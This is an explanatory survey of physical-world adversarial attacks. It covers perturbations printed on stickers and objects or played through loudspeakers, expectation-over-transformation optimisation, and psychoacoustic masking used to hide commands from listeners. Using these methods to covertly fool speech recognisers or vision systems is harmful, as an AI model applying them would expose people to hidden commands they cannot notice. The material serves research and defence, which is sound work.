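# The trade-off between robustness and perceptibility in physical-world adversarial attacks

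## Adversarial perturbations and what happens to them between the file and the sensor

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, sound or other input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the simplest attacks, the attacker gives the model the altered file directly. Many real systems take their input from a camera or microphone instead, so the attacker has to print the picture or play the sound, which often alters the perturbation enough to disable it. Attackers therefore face a trade-off between robustness (how often the perturbation still works after such alterations) and perceptibility, because a stronger perturbation keeps working after more alteration but is easier for people to notice.

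The best-known image example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a pattern to it with a strength of 0.007 on the network's own scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The network labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018). The two pictures look the same to a person.

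Goodfellow and his co-authors explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. Take a linear model with n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. If every input moves by ε in whichever direction raises the output, the output rises by εmn. No single pixel changes visibly, but an image has a great many pixel values, and the small changes all raise the output. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its changes cancel out. A perturbation can therefore lose its effect without getting any weaker if something on the way to the model stops the changes from all raising the output together. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports that most convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, are still vulnerable to such perturbations.

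The usual starting point for speech is Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns recordings into text (*Audio Adversarial Examples*, 2018). For each of 100 clips from a public speech collection, they picked ten wrong sentences and found perturbations that made DeepSpeech produce each one exactly. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 decibels (dB) below the recording's, or about a thirty-fifth of its amplitude. They compare this to the difference in loudness between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room.

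Both attacks have the form x' = x + δ, where x is the original input, δ the perturbation and x' the adversarial example. The attacker searches for a δ that fools the model f while its size stays within a perturbation budget, ε. Size is usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel or audio sample. Image researchers mostly quote ε on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values, so ε = 8 allows each value to change by up to 8. The panda attack was untargeted, meaning any wrong label would have counted as success. Carlini and Wagner's attack was targeted because they chose the output in advance. Untargeted attacks on speech recognition are less interesting, since many only produce spelling mistakes.

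Both were also white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can calculate how a small change to each pixel or sample would affect the output. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs. When the input has to cross a room, the model receives t(x + δ), where t is the transformation (everything that alters the input between the attacker's file and the model). Knowing f gives the attacker no information about t.

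### From the loudspeaker to the recogniser's features

The loudspeaker is the first obstacle. It strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, and *AS2T* (2022), which presents an attack on speaker recognition, notes that this effect differs between loudspeaker models. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) explains that any part of a perturbation outside the range of human hearing, roughly 20 to 20,000 Hz, is lost because ordinary loudspeakers do not reproduce it and microphones often filter it out.

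Next comes the room. Sound reaches the microphone directly and then again by way of the walls, the floor and the furniture, so a single click arrives as a burst of delayed, weaker clicks. A recording of that burst is the room impulse response, r. For the arithmetic, any other sound is a long row of clicks of different strengths, one per sample in the file, and each of them sets off its own copy of the burst. Scale every copy to the strength of its sample, start it at the moment of its sample, and add them all up. This operation is convolution, and x * r denotes the result:

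(x * r)(n) = Σ x(m) · r(n − m), summed over the samples m up to n.

*IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) models playback in this way. The response depends on the room's size, surfaces and contents, and on the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, so an attacker without access to the room can't know it exactly. The reverberation time, T60, partly describes the response. It is the time the sound level takes to fall by 60 dB, or to a thousandth of the original amplitude. In one of the paper's simulated rooms, which measures 8 metres by 7, T60 is 0.4 seconds.

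Convolution is linear, so a room with impulse response r turns a recording x with an added perturbation δ into x * r + δ * r. Echo therefore weakens the recording and the perturbation roughly equally. It also changes the perturbation's shape by altering the strength and timing of each frequency, and the attacker had tuned δ to the original strengths and timings.

Researchers either simulate room responses from the dimensions of an imaginary room or measure them by playing a brief signal in a real room and recording the result. Measured responses also include the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which uses perturbations to protect speakers' privacy, draws on 615 measured responses. Expectation over transformation uses such collections to optimise a perturbation for its average effect over many sampled rooms.

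The microphone picks up background noise along with the playback, and the noise matters more the louder it is relative to the playback. Turning up the volume helps only up to a point. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) reports tests in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs echoes, with the microphone close to the loudspeaker. Loud signals exceeded the microphone's range, the tops of the waves were cut off, and the attack's error rate rose. Recording hardware also responds weakly near the highest frequency it can capture.

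Which of these losses does the most damage depends on the set-up. *Metamorph*, by Chen, Shangguan and colleagues, attributes the distortion mainly to the uneven frequency response of the devices and of the path through the air. Distance must matter too, because close to the loudspeaker the direct sound dominates its echoes. Some "over the air" tests, in which a loudspeaker plays the audio and a microphone records it, cover only a short distance. Yakura and Sakuma put their microphone about half a metre from the loudspeaker. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) reports a much noisier test, outdoors in Hollywood on a busy Friday evening, with the microphone 18 inches (46 cm) away.

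Most speech recognition systems reduce a microphone recording to a compact set of features before passing them to the neural network. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) describe the usual sequence in *SoK*. The system filters out high frequencies and cuts the sound into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. For each frame, it computes the strength of each frequency, rescales the result to imitate human hearing, and keeps only the components that carry most of the information. A white-box attacker can allow for these steps in advance because they are part of the system under attack, but echo still makes the attacker's calculation inaccurate. With a reverberation time of 0.4 seconds, the sound that the attacker placed in one frame spills into later frames and fades by only about 3 dB every 20 milliseconds. The recording also rarely starts on the same sample as the file, so the frame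 boundaries fall in different places.

### From the printer to the camera

Printers and screens can reproduce only some of the colours that an image file can specify, as *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) notes, and they render the rest with some error. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) measured a mean squared error of 0.014 between the file of one adversarial sticker and a photograph of the printout. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical error of about 30 steps on the 255-step scale, well above the perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 steps that are common in this research. Part of the error is a consistent colour shift, however. In the same paper, the output of a small network trained to map file colours to photographed colours was closer to the printed sticker than the original file was.

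A consistent shift in pixel values harms adversarial perturbations less than blur, noise or compression does. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied simple transformations one at a time to 1,000 images with ε = 16 and counted how many adversarial images the classifier then got right again. Changes of brightness and contrast disabled fewer than 5% of the perturbations from two of their three methods, and fewer than 20% from the third, which produces the subtlest patterns. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression disabled up to 80 or 90% of those from the subtler methods. This fits Goodfellow's addition argument, because a brightness change moves all pixels together and preserves the differences between them, whereas blur averages neighbouring pixels, so opposite changes cancel.

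Lighting and viewpoint are harder to specify because they keep changing. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) note that when a passing car photographs a road sign, the distance and angle vary continuously, the light and weather change, and dirt may cover the lens or the sign. The background changes as well, so the attacker can't hide any of the perturbation there. From further away, the sign covers fewer pixels and fine detail merges. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports that changing the distance severely disrupted most of the attacks it tested.

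The camera then adds its own noise and lens errors. Eykholt and his colleagues conclude that a change too faint for the sensor to register cannot affect the model. There is therefore a physical limit to how subtle a printed perturbation can be and still work, and it depends on the camera.

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed six images on an office laser printer and photographed them with a phone. The classifier recognised five of the six originals, both as files and as photographs. With perturbations of ε = 4 computed without accounting for printing, it recognised none of the files but three of the photographs. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a transformation can undo much of the attack while leaving the picture usable.

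### Measuring the two sides

Robustness is easier to measure than perceptibility. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. For speech, an attempt normally counts as a success only if the model transcribes the whole target sentence without a mistake, which is a severe test. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports that Lingvo, a strong speech recognition system of the time, transcribed only 58.6% of 1,000 ordinary recordings without a mistake.

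Word error rate measures how close a transcript is to a reference text. It is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference. On those same recordings, Lingvo's word error rate was 4.47%. In attack studies the reference is usually the attacker's target sentence, so a lower rate means a better attack. If the target is "open the front door" and the model returns "open the door", the word error rate is 25%, but the attempt counts as a failure in the success rate.

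For perceptibility, the common shorthand in audio is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the average power of the original, P(x), with that of the perturbation, P(δ):

SNR = 10 · log₁₀ (P(x) / P(δ)), in decibels.

A higher SNR means a weaker perturbation. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so at 20 dB the perturbation has a hundredth of the original's power and a tenth of its amplitude. Doubling its amplitude lowers the SNR by about 6 dB. At 0 dB the two have equal power. Carlini and Wagner's 31 dB figure is a ratio of peaks instead of average powers, so it does not convert directly into an SNR. Neither measure is enough to determine what a listener hears, because a faint hiss that is obvious in a pause is inaudible under a loud chord. Later attacks exploit this effect by keeping the perturbation below the masking threshold, the level under which the original sound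 hides it.

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call a perturbation imperceptible if people cannot detect it and inconspicuous if it may be visible but does not look suspicious. The black and white stickers that Eykholt's group put on a stop sign are inconspicuous because drivers can see them but they resemble graffiti. Such cases still count as adversarial examples, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) calls it a common misunderstanding that the definition requires imperceptibility. The distinction matters when comparing results, because an attacker who only needs a perturbation to be inconspicuous can use a far larger ε.

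### Quiet attacks that failed in the air and loud ones that worked

The first targeted attacks to work through a loudspeaker, from 2016 onwards, synthesised new sounds and aimed them at older recognition systems without neural networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack could alter any existing recording and was far quieter, but their examples stopped working when played over the air. Slight random noise, too weak to affect the transcription of normal speech, also broke them. Carlini and Wagner could make the perturbation withstand such noise by raising its level by about 10 dB, roughly three times the amplitude. Making it survive MP3 compression required an increase of about 15 dB.

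Qin's group later tested the same method on Lingvo, where its success rate in simulated rooms was 0%. The word error rate for unaltered speech rose to 15.42% in those rooms, so the system still got most words right. Although the perturbations measured as quiet, many people could hear them. When listeners heard a single clip and had to say whether it contained any noise, 66% said yes for these adversarial clips, against 19% for clean ones.

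Yakura and Sakuma took the opposite approach in the same year, as did CommanderSong, which hid commands in songs but needed a sizeable perturbation. Yakura and Sakuma built echo, noise and hardware limits into the optimisation and attacked DeepSpeech with two four-second music clips and three short phrases. Their quietest versions that succeeded in all ten playbacks had SNRs between 0.2 and 13.4 dB. The perturbation has about a fifth of the music's amplitude at 13.4 dB and nearly the same amplitude as the music at 0.2 dB, the figure for "ok google" over a Bach cello suite. No participant in their listening experiment made out the target phrase, but a perturbation that strong is hardly imperceptible.

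## Why surviving more transformations takes a larger perturbation

Carlini and Wagner's recordings had to fool DeepSpeech only as files, whereas Yakura and Sakuma's music clips had to fool it under a range of echoes. Each echo, viewing angle or change of light that a perturbation has to survive rules out some of the perturbations an attacker could otherwise use, often including the smallest. Attackers commonly search the rest using expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced for images and 3D-printed objects in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018).

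### The objective and the sampling loop

An ordinary targeted attack makes the chosen label y as probable as possible while keeping x' within ε of x. EOT puts a random transformation t between x' and the model and optimises the average result:

maximise E[log P(y | t(x'))], subject to E[d(t(x'), t(x))] < ε.

Here E is the average over T, the collection of transformations the attacker chooses. P(y | t(x')) is the probability the model gives to y after the transformation, and d is a measure of distance. The logarithm is never above zero, but it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Easy successes therefore can't fully make up for transformations under which the attack fails badly.

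The distance is measured between t(x') and t(x), the inputs as they reach the model, rather than between the two files. This matters most for solid objects, where the attacker alters a texture (the flat colour pattern that wraps around the object) and the camera sees only part of it, from some angle. For a given pose, each pixel of the view is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a background, so rendering reduces to t(x) = Mx + b, where the matrix M determines which parts of the texture appear where in the view.

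Measuring distance after the transformation also gives less weight to a perturbation that fades along the way. If the channel halves the perturbation but not the picture, the attacker can double the perturbation in the file, and the measured distance will be the same as if nothing had faded. This is a fair measure of what a person viewing the camera's image would notice, but it understates what someone standing next to the printed object would notice.

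In practice, Athalye and his co-authors drop the hard limit and subtract a penalty:

maximise E[log P(y | t(x')) − λ · d(t(x'), t(x))].

λ sets how much success the attacker will give up for a smaller change. A higher λ gives fainter perturbations that fail more often. Running the search at several values of λ traces a trade-off frontier, the best robustness this method reaches at each value of the distance d. The distance is measured in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances correspond roughly to equal perceived differences.

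Nobody can compute the average over endlessly many transformations exactly, so the attacker estimates it in a loop:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations from T.
2. Apply each of them to the current x' and to x, and run the model on each transformed x'.
3. For each one, calculate how a small change to every value of x' would change the objective. This means differentiating through the transformation as well as the model.
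4. Average these gradients and move x' a small step in the resulting direction.
5. Clip any values that have left the valid range, then start again with new transformations.

Averaging in step 4 works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out. Computation limits the batch size. Athalye's group used 40 poses per batch for solid objects and reused up to 80% of them from one step to the next, because rendering new poses takes a lot of computation. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), an attack on traffic signs, samples only four transformations per step. *TRAP* (2026) still uses the method for printed patches, together with models of perspective and printer colours.

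### Each transformation is one more constraint

Suppose the model, the original, the target and the way of measuring δ in the file are all fixed, and consider the set of perturbations that work under one particular transformation. Requiring them to work under another transformation as well may remove some perturbations from the set, but it cannot add any. The smallest perturbation that works is therefore at least as large as before.

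The argument requires measuring every perturbation with the same distance metric. EOT's own distance is an average over the transformations in T, so adding a transformation changes the metric as well as the task. For instance, adding a strong blur could lower the average distance even though the perturbation in the file has grown.

An image of two pixels can show how much larger the perturbation has to be, because a perturbation to it can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Suppose the model is linear, so its score rises by the distance the arrow extends along one fixed direction, and the attack succeeds once the score has risen by m. With no transformation, the shortest arrow that succeeds points along that direction and has length m.

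Suppose the channel can turn the arrow by any angle up to θ, either way. An arrow of length ℓ along the best direction then raises the score by only ℓ cos θ in the worst case, so it needs a length of

ℓ = m / cos θ.

That is 1.15m for turns of up to 30° and 2m for turns of up to 60°. Aiming the arrow off to one side doesn't help, because any gain against turns in one direction is lost against turns in the other. At 90°, no length is enough. The angle represents how far the channel scrambles the perturbation. Tilting a photograph by 30° is a different operation, which moves thousands of pixels at once. Athalye and his colleagues give a realistic counterpart of the 90° case, in which a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value and no adversarial example can survive.

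If the channel attenuates the perturbation by half, the attacker has to make it twice as large. The increases needed for attenuation and rotation multiply, so if a channel halves the perturbation and also turns it by up to 60°, the attacker needs one of size 4m. Attenuation has this effect when the channel weakens the perturbation more than the original, as blur does to fine pixel patterns. Turning down a loudspeaker in a silent room weakens both equally, so their ratio stays the same.

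With more than two pixels, the required length of the perturbation depends on how similar the directions are that the model responds to under each transformation. If k transformations each make the model respond to a different direction, all at right angles to one another, the perturbation needs a component of m along every one of them. By Pythagoras, its length is then m√k, or 10m for a hundred transformations. If the model responds to the same direction under all hundred, a length of m is enough.

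### Formal bounds

Two theoretical papers quantify closely related problems. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked how long a perturbation must be to change a classifier's output if it can use only k randomly chosen directions out of the input's n. For a linear classifier, once k reaches a few hundred, this minimum length is very likely to be close to √(n/k) times the unrestricted minimum. The same scaling holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between the classes is flat enough near the image.

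A channel that erases everything outside those k directions constrains the attacker in the same way. If 1% of the directions survive, the perturbation must be ten times larger, which the paper notes may still be imperceptible in a complex image. If only one random direction survives, the attacker is effectively using random noise, and the perturbation must be about √n times larger, or nearly 400 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Real channels don't erase directions at random, though. Blur and compression mainly remove fine detail, so an attacker who avoids fine detail will need a smaller perturbation than the formula suggests, and one who relies on it will need a larger one.

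Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, studied universal perturbations, which have to work on most images. Each extra image adds a constraint, just as an extra transformation does. Suppose each image on its own needs a perturbation of length 1, and these perturbations all lie close to a space of k dimensions. If the class boundaries are flat, a perturbation with a length of order √k is enough to fool the classifier on most images, provided the attacker may reverse its sign from image to image. This is the same square root as in the right-angle case.

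However, this is an upper bound, and it is loose for deep networks. The paper finds that their decision boundaries curve in similar ways around many images, so one modest perturbation can cross many boundaries at once. Because of this shared structure, meeting extra constraints takes little additional perturbation. Neither paper derives a minimum perturbation size for surviving echo, printing or a change of viewpoint, so the evidence for those has to come from experiments.

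### Photographs, textures and a turtle

Athalye and colleagues first tried EOT on flat images. They took 1,000 photographs, picked a random wrong label for each, and optimised the perturbations to work under random rotation of up to 22.5° either way, rescaling, shifts, brightness changes and noise. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label under 96.4% of random transformations. The mean distance from the original was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel in LAB colour space.

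The next experiment used ten simulated 3D objects with 20 random target labels each, for a total of 200 textures. Each texture had to work from any side, at various viewing distances and against various plain backgrounds. The average success rate fell to 83.4%, and the perturbation distance rose to 5.9 × 10⁻³, about a hundred times larger than before.

They also printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. They added printing errors, camera noise and a wider range of lighting to T for these objects. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. Counting all wrong labels, the figures were 98% and 90%.

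The paper concludes, "Generally, the larger the distribution, the larger the perturbation required." It gives the example that surviving rotation of up to 30° takes a smaller perturbation than surviving rotation, shifts and rescaling together, but it reports no measurements for this comparison. It also predicts that a more accurate printer, or a finer model of the printer's colours, would have allowed a smaller perturbation. Either would narrow the range of colour errors that the attack has to survive.

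The hundredfold gap also suggests that surviving more transformations takes a larger perturbation, especially since the textures needed a larger change and still succeeded less often. But the comparison isn't controlled. The constraint argument applies when one set of transformations contains the other, and here neither does. The flat images had to survive noise, which the simulated objects did not, while the objects had to survive being seen from behind. The originals also differed, since the flat images started as photographs and the textures started as the surfaces of ten 3D models.

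The penalty weight, λ, also differed. All the flat images had the same λ, but for the textures the researchers tried four values and took the smallest that kept the success rate at about 90% in a test. A smaller λ allows a larger perturbation. These choices account for an unknown part of the factor of a hundred.

### One perturbation for many images

Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, come closer to a controlled test because they fix the size limit and measure the success rate. Their attacker doesn't know in advance what the camera will see. For example, a sticker on the lens has to work on whatever comes into view, and it may shift or fade. In their simulations, they transform only the perturbation, then add it to the image. They count a transformed perturbation as working if it fools the classifier on more than 60% of test images.

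On ImageNet photographs, 35.9% of ordinary universal perturbations survived random shifts of up to two pixels, and none survived random rotations of up to 20°. A plain gradient search that averages over sampled transformations, much as EOT does, raised these figures to 96.1% and 69.9%. Xu and Singh's own algorithm, which keeps refining the perturbation until its estimated robustness is high enough, reached 97.1% and 93.2%.

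The next experiment combined the same two-pixel shifts with small rotations, shearing, rescaling and brightness changes, keeping the model and the limit on perturbation size the same. Covering this larger set of transformations, which contains the original one, lowered survival from 97.1% to 86.4% with the paper's algorithm and from 96.1% to 63.1% with the plain search.

Even on untransformed images, perturbations built to survive the combined set of transformations fooled the classifier less often than ordinary universal perturbations of the same size (91.3% against 95.5%). Xu and Singh also prove a theorem about how accurately they can estimate survival, which shows that 738 random transformations put the estimate within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The theorem does not address how large a perturbation has to be.

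Perturbations optimised against many transformations are also less robust to each one than perturbations optimised against that transformation alone. Those that Xu and Singh optimised against fog alone survived fog in 95.2% of cases but JPEG compression in only 3.9%. Those they optimised against a broad mixture of generic distortions that included neither fog nor JPEG survived fog in 78.8% of cases and JPEG in 73.3%.

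Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) directly measured how much harder it is for one perturbation to work on more images in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*. They divided small colour photographs into groups, gave each group one shared perturbation, and limited every pixel change to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 steps out of 255. The results for one network, GoogLeNet, were as follows.

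| Images sharing one perturbation | Images misclassified | Groups with every image misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 32.7% |
| 5 | 71.8% | 19.6% |
| 10 | 59.0% | 0.4% |

The last column would fall even if the success rate per image stayed constant, because ten successes in a row are less likely than two. The middle column measures the loss better, and it falls by 26 percentage points.

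### When an added transformation costs little

A perturbation optimised to survive one transformation often survives others too. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) optimised perturbations against random noise only, and they also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression much better than ordinary ones. But how well this robustness carries over depends on the transformation. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (2025) optimised perturbations against one transformation at a time, at a fixed ε, and tested them on 30 transformations. Some carried over well, but those optimised only against a horizontal flip did poorly on nearly all the others.

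Sometimes an attack can survive more transformations with almost no increase in perturbation size. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) attacked networks that label every pixel of an image. Randomly transforming the input greatly weakened an attack that ignored the transformations. When the attack used EOT, it did about as much damage at the same ε as it had done without the transformations.

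Ordinary attacks are not optimised to survive transformations, so they can often gain some robustness before the perturbation has to grow. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), an image attack on AI agents that operate computers, kept its perturbation budget at 8 steps out of 255. Its success rate after JPEG compression was 22.6%, and optimising with compression in mind raised that to 41.3%. The constraint argument applies to the best possible attack at each perturbation size, and an attack designed only for digital files can be much less robust than that.

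EOT's requirement is also weaker than the constraint argument assumes, because EOT optimises an average and doesn't require success every time. Suppose the channel turns the arrow in the earlier example by a random angle of up to 60°, with every angle equally likely. The arrow needs a length of only 1.21m to raise the score by m on average, compared with 2m to raise it by m at every angle. But at the shorter length, it raises the score by less than m whenever the angle exceeds about 34°, which happens 43% of the time. The logarithm in EOT's objective reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

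Wang's group found the same pattern in real networks. They made six versions of each image by flipping it, cropping it and changing its brightness and tones, and kept the perturbation budget at about 8 steps out of 255. On one network, averaging over the transformations, as EOT does, fooled the network on 85% of the versions, but on all six versions for only 56% of the images. Giving more weight to whichever transformation the attack was handling worst raised the all-six rate to 60%. The success rate rose from 78% to 82% on horizontally flipped images and fell from 89% to 88% on the unaltered originals. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) studies a similar trade-off for patches between success and the range of positions, scales and rotations covered.

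A weak optimiser can make the perturbation needed to survive random transformations seem much larger than it is. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) attacked a classifier that randomly transforms every image before labelling it. With ε = 16, the standard EOT attack left it 70.8% accurate on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, but a better search at the same ε left it 6.3% accurate. An ordinary classifier without the random transformations dropped to 0%.

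The explanation is noise in the gradients. Each batch of random transformations gives a somewhat different direction, so a simple search keeps changing course. Sitawarin and colleagues used a loss function whose gradients vary less and an optimiser that averages over past steps, but the attack still needed more than a thousand steps to level off. On smaller images with ε = 8, the improvement was slight, from 33.8% to 29.9%, so in that setting surviving the transformations may really have required a larger perturbation.

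An attack search may miss the smallest perturbation that works, so the size an experiment reports is only an upper bound on the size an attacker needs. Requiring the perturbation to survive another transformation can even lead a poor search to a smaller perturbation, if it happens to keep the search from getting stuck, although it can never reduce the true minimum.

A perturbation's size is also different from its perceptibility. Athalye's group used a colour space chosen to match human vision, and many of their images were indistinguishable from the originals, but others had visible marks. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) recommends that researchers report the whole frontier instead of the success rate at a single ε, and use several measures of image quality. It studies only digital attacks and acknowledges that such measures can't replace human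 judgement.

The constraint argument holds for pixel distance and would also hold for a perfect measure of what people notice. Adding transformations to the list could never make the least noticeable perturbation that works any less noticeable. But the smallest perturbation in pixels or audio samples may not be the least noticeable, because a busy texture or a loud note can hide a larger change.

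## How audibility is measured and built into an attack's objective

A limit on a perturbation's amplitude is a poor predictor of whether people will hear it, partly because the ear is far more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. Qin and colleagues use a standard formula for the threshold in quiet, the faintest level a person can hear when nothing else is playing. By that formula, a 3,300 Hz tone becomes audible at −5 dB and a 100 Hz tone at 23 dB, where 0 dB is close to the faintest audible sound. The low tone can therefore have about 25 times the amplitude of the high one and be no easier to hear.

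Two perturbations with the same energy can also differ in audibility. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 people rated speech with adversarial perturbations better than speech with white noise of equal energy, most clearly at higher levels.

Audibility also depends on timing. In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) attacked a system that recognises one-word commands, using universal perturbations, each meant to work on any recording of a particular word. Earlier papers had accepted perturbations whose peak was at least 32 dB below the recording's peak. In every class of recording except silence, about 90% or more of the clips met this standard.

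But the peak of such a recording comes from the spoken word, while the perturbation also runs through the quiet stretches before and after it. In about half of the cases, the perturbation's average level in those stretches was less than 20 dB below the recording's. The researchers' web page of sound examples, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, includes a perturbation that is 32 dB below the recording by the usual measure. By their own measure, which treats the quiet stretches separately, it is only 7 dB below, or nearly half the amplitude.

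Vadillo and Santana then gave 18 listeners an ABX test. In each trial, people heard the clean clip and the perturbed clip in either order, then a third clip identical to one of them, and said which one it matched. They were right in 97.2% of trials with quiet recordings and 91.7% with medium ones. With loud recordings they were right in 55.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although with only 36 trials the true figure could be from 38% to 72%. The journal version (Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida, 2022) used 36 listeners and reached the same conclusion about the usual measures. These results concern universal perturbations, which have to be larger than those made for a single recording. Single-recording perturbations seemed so clearly inaudible in early trials that the researchers did not test them.

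### The masking threshold, step by step

A loud sound makes fainter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect known as masking. MP3 compression relies on it to discard sounds that nobody would hear, and attackers have borrowed the same model of hearing to find out where a perturbation can hide. The version that Qin's group used has four steps:

1. Compute the short-time spectrum. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds), starting a new one every 32 milliseconds, and calculate the power at each frequency in decibels. Shift the scale so that the loudest component is at 96 dB.
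2. Find the maskers. These are peaks in the spectrum that exceed the threshold in quiet and have no stronger component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones.
3. Work out what each masker hides. At its own frequency, it hides sounds up to a level somewhat below its own. Further away it hides less.
4. Combine everything. At each frequency, add up the power of all the maskers' thresholds and the threshold in quiet. The total is the masking threshold.

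In the third step, for example, the formulas in Qin's paper imply that a 70 dB tone at 1,250 Hz, about 10 on the Bark scale, hides sounds of up to 61 dB at its own frequency. It hides sounds of up to 34 dB one Bark lower, near 1,080 Hz, and up to 45 dB one Bark higher, near 1,450 Hz. Masking extends further towards higher frequencies than towards lower ones, and the difference grows with the loudness of the masker. In the fourth step, two maskers that each hide sounds of up to 40 dB at some frequency together hide sounds of up to 43 dB there, because doubling the power adds 3 dB.

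The full model distinguishes tonal maskers, which have their energy at a single frequency, like a held note, from noise-like maskers, which spread it over a band, like the hiss of an "s". Noise-like maskers hide more sound. Qin's group treated every masker as tonal, which sets the threshold lower and limits the attacker to a smaller perturbation. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* and *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) keep the distinction, so the noisy parts of speech can hide a larger perturbation.

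### From a threshold to a penalty

Qin's group built the threshold into the attack with a hinge loss, a penalty that is zero up to a limit and grows beyond it:

ℓ_θ = average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0).

Here p(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k and θ(k) is the masking threshold there, both in decibels. Suppose the thresholds at three frequencies are 40, 35 and 20 dB and the perturbation's levels are 38, 39 and 15 dB. Only the second level exceeds its threshold, so the excesses are 0, 4 and 0 dB, and the penalty is their average, 1.33 dB. A plain average of the differences would be −1 dB, which would wrongly suggest that the perturbation is inaudible, because the negative differences at two frequencies would cancel the audible excess at the other.

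The attacker then minimises

ℓ = ℓ_net + α · ℓ_θ,

where ℓ_net measures how far the model is from producing the target sentence and α sets the importance of staying hidden. Below the threshold the penalty is zero, so the attacker can enlarge the perturbation there at no cost. This moves the perturbation out of the pauses and into the parts of the recording that can cover it.

Qin's group replaced decibels with plain power in the calculation because the logarithm made the optimisation unstable. An excess of 4 dB over a threshold of 35 dB is now penalised about 32 times as heavily as the same excess over a threshold of 20 dB, so excesses in the quiet parts have less influence on the search.

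*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* instead uses a gradual penalty that applies even to inaudible energy. It multiplies the perturbation's power at each frequency by a weight that falls by a factor of four for every 10 dB rise in the threshold.

Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked software that removes background noise from speech. After every step of the search, they cut any component of the perturbation that exceeded its threshold back to that threshold. They also lowered all the thresholds by 12 dB, which limits the amplitude to a quarter of what the model of hearing would allow, because listeners in earlier studies, including Qin's, could still detect perturbations built with the standard thresholds. In their ABX test, the perturbations were generally imperceptible, with some variation between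 listeners and between clips.

### What the masking model leaves out

An audio file does not specify its playback volume, so setting the loudest component to 96 dB is only a convention. If a listener turns up the volume, the recording and the perturbation get louder together, but the threshold in quiet stays the same. Parts of the perturbation that were inaudible only because they fell below that threshold may then become audible. The risk is greatest in pauses, where there is little speech to mask them. With a strong masking penalty, the attack in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* put most of its energy at high frequencies, especially where nobody was speaking. Schwarzer's group converted the recording to explicit sound pressure levels, but any such conversion assumes a playback volume.

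A masking threshold calculated from the audio file also doesn't account for the listener's surroundings. Traffic or conversation can hide a perturbation that would be audible through headphones in a quiet room. A loudspeaker or room can also strengthen the perturbation's frequency more than the masker's, raising it above the threshold. Qin's group calculated the threshold from the original file, reasoning that echo multiplies the recording and the perturbation by the same factor at each frequency. This approximation is good only if the room affects the masker's and the perturbation's frequencies about equally.

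The basic model also handles each window separately, and a 128-millisecond window can contain the end of a pause and the start of a word. The word raises the threshold for the whole window, including the pause. Loud sounds do mask faint ones just before and after them, and Schwarzer's group added this effect to their thresholds, but the masking before a loud sound lasts much less than 128 milliseconds.

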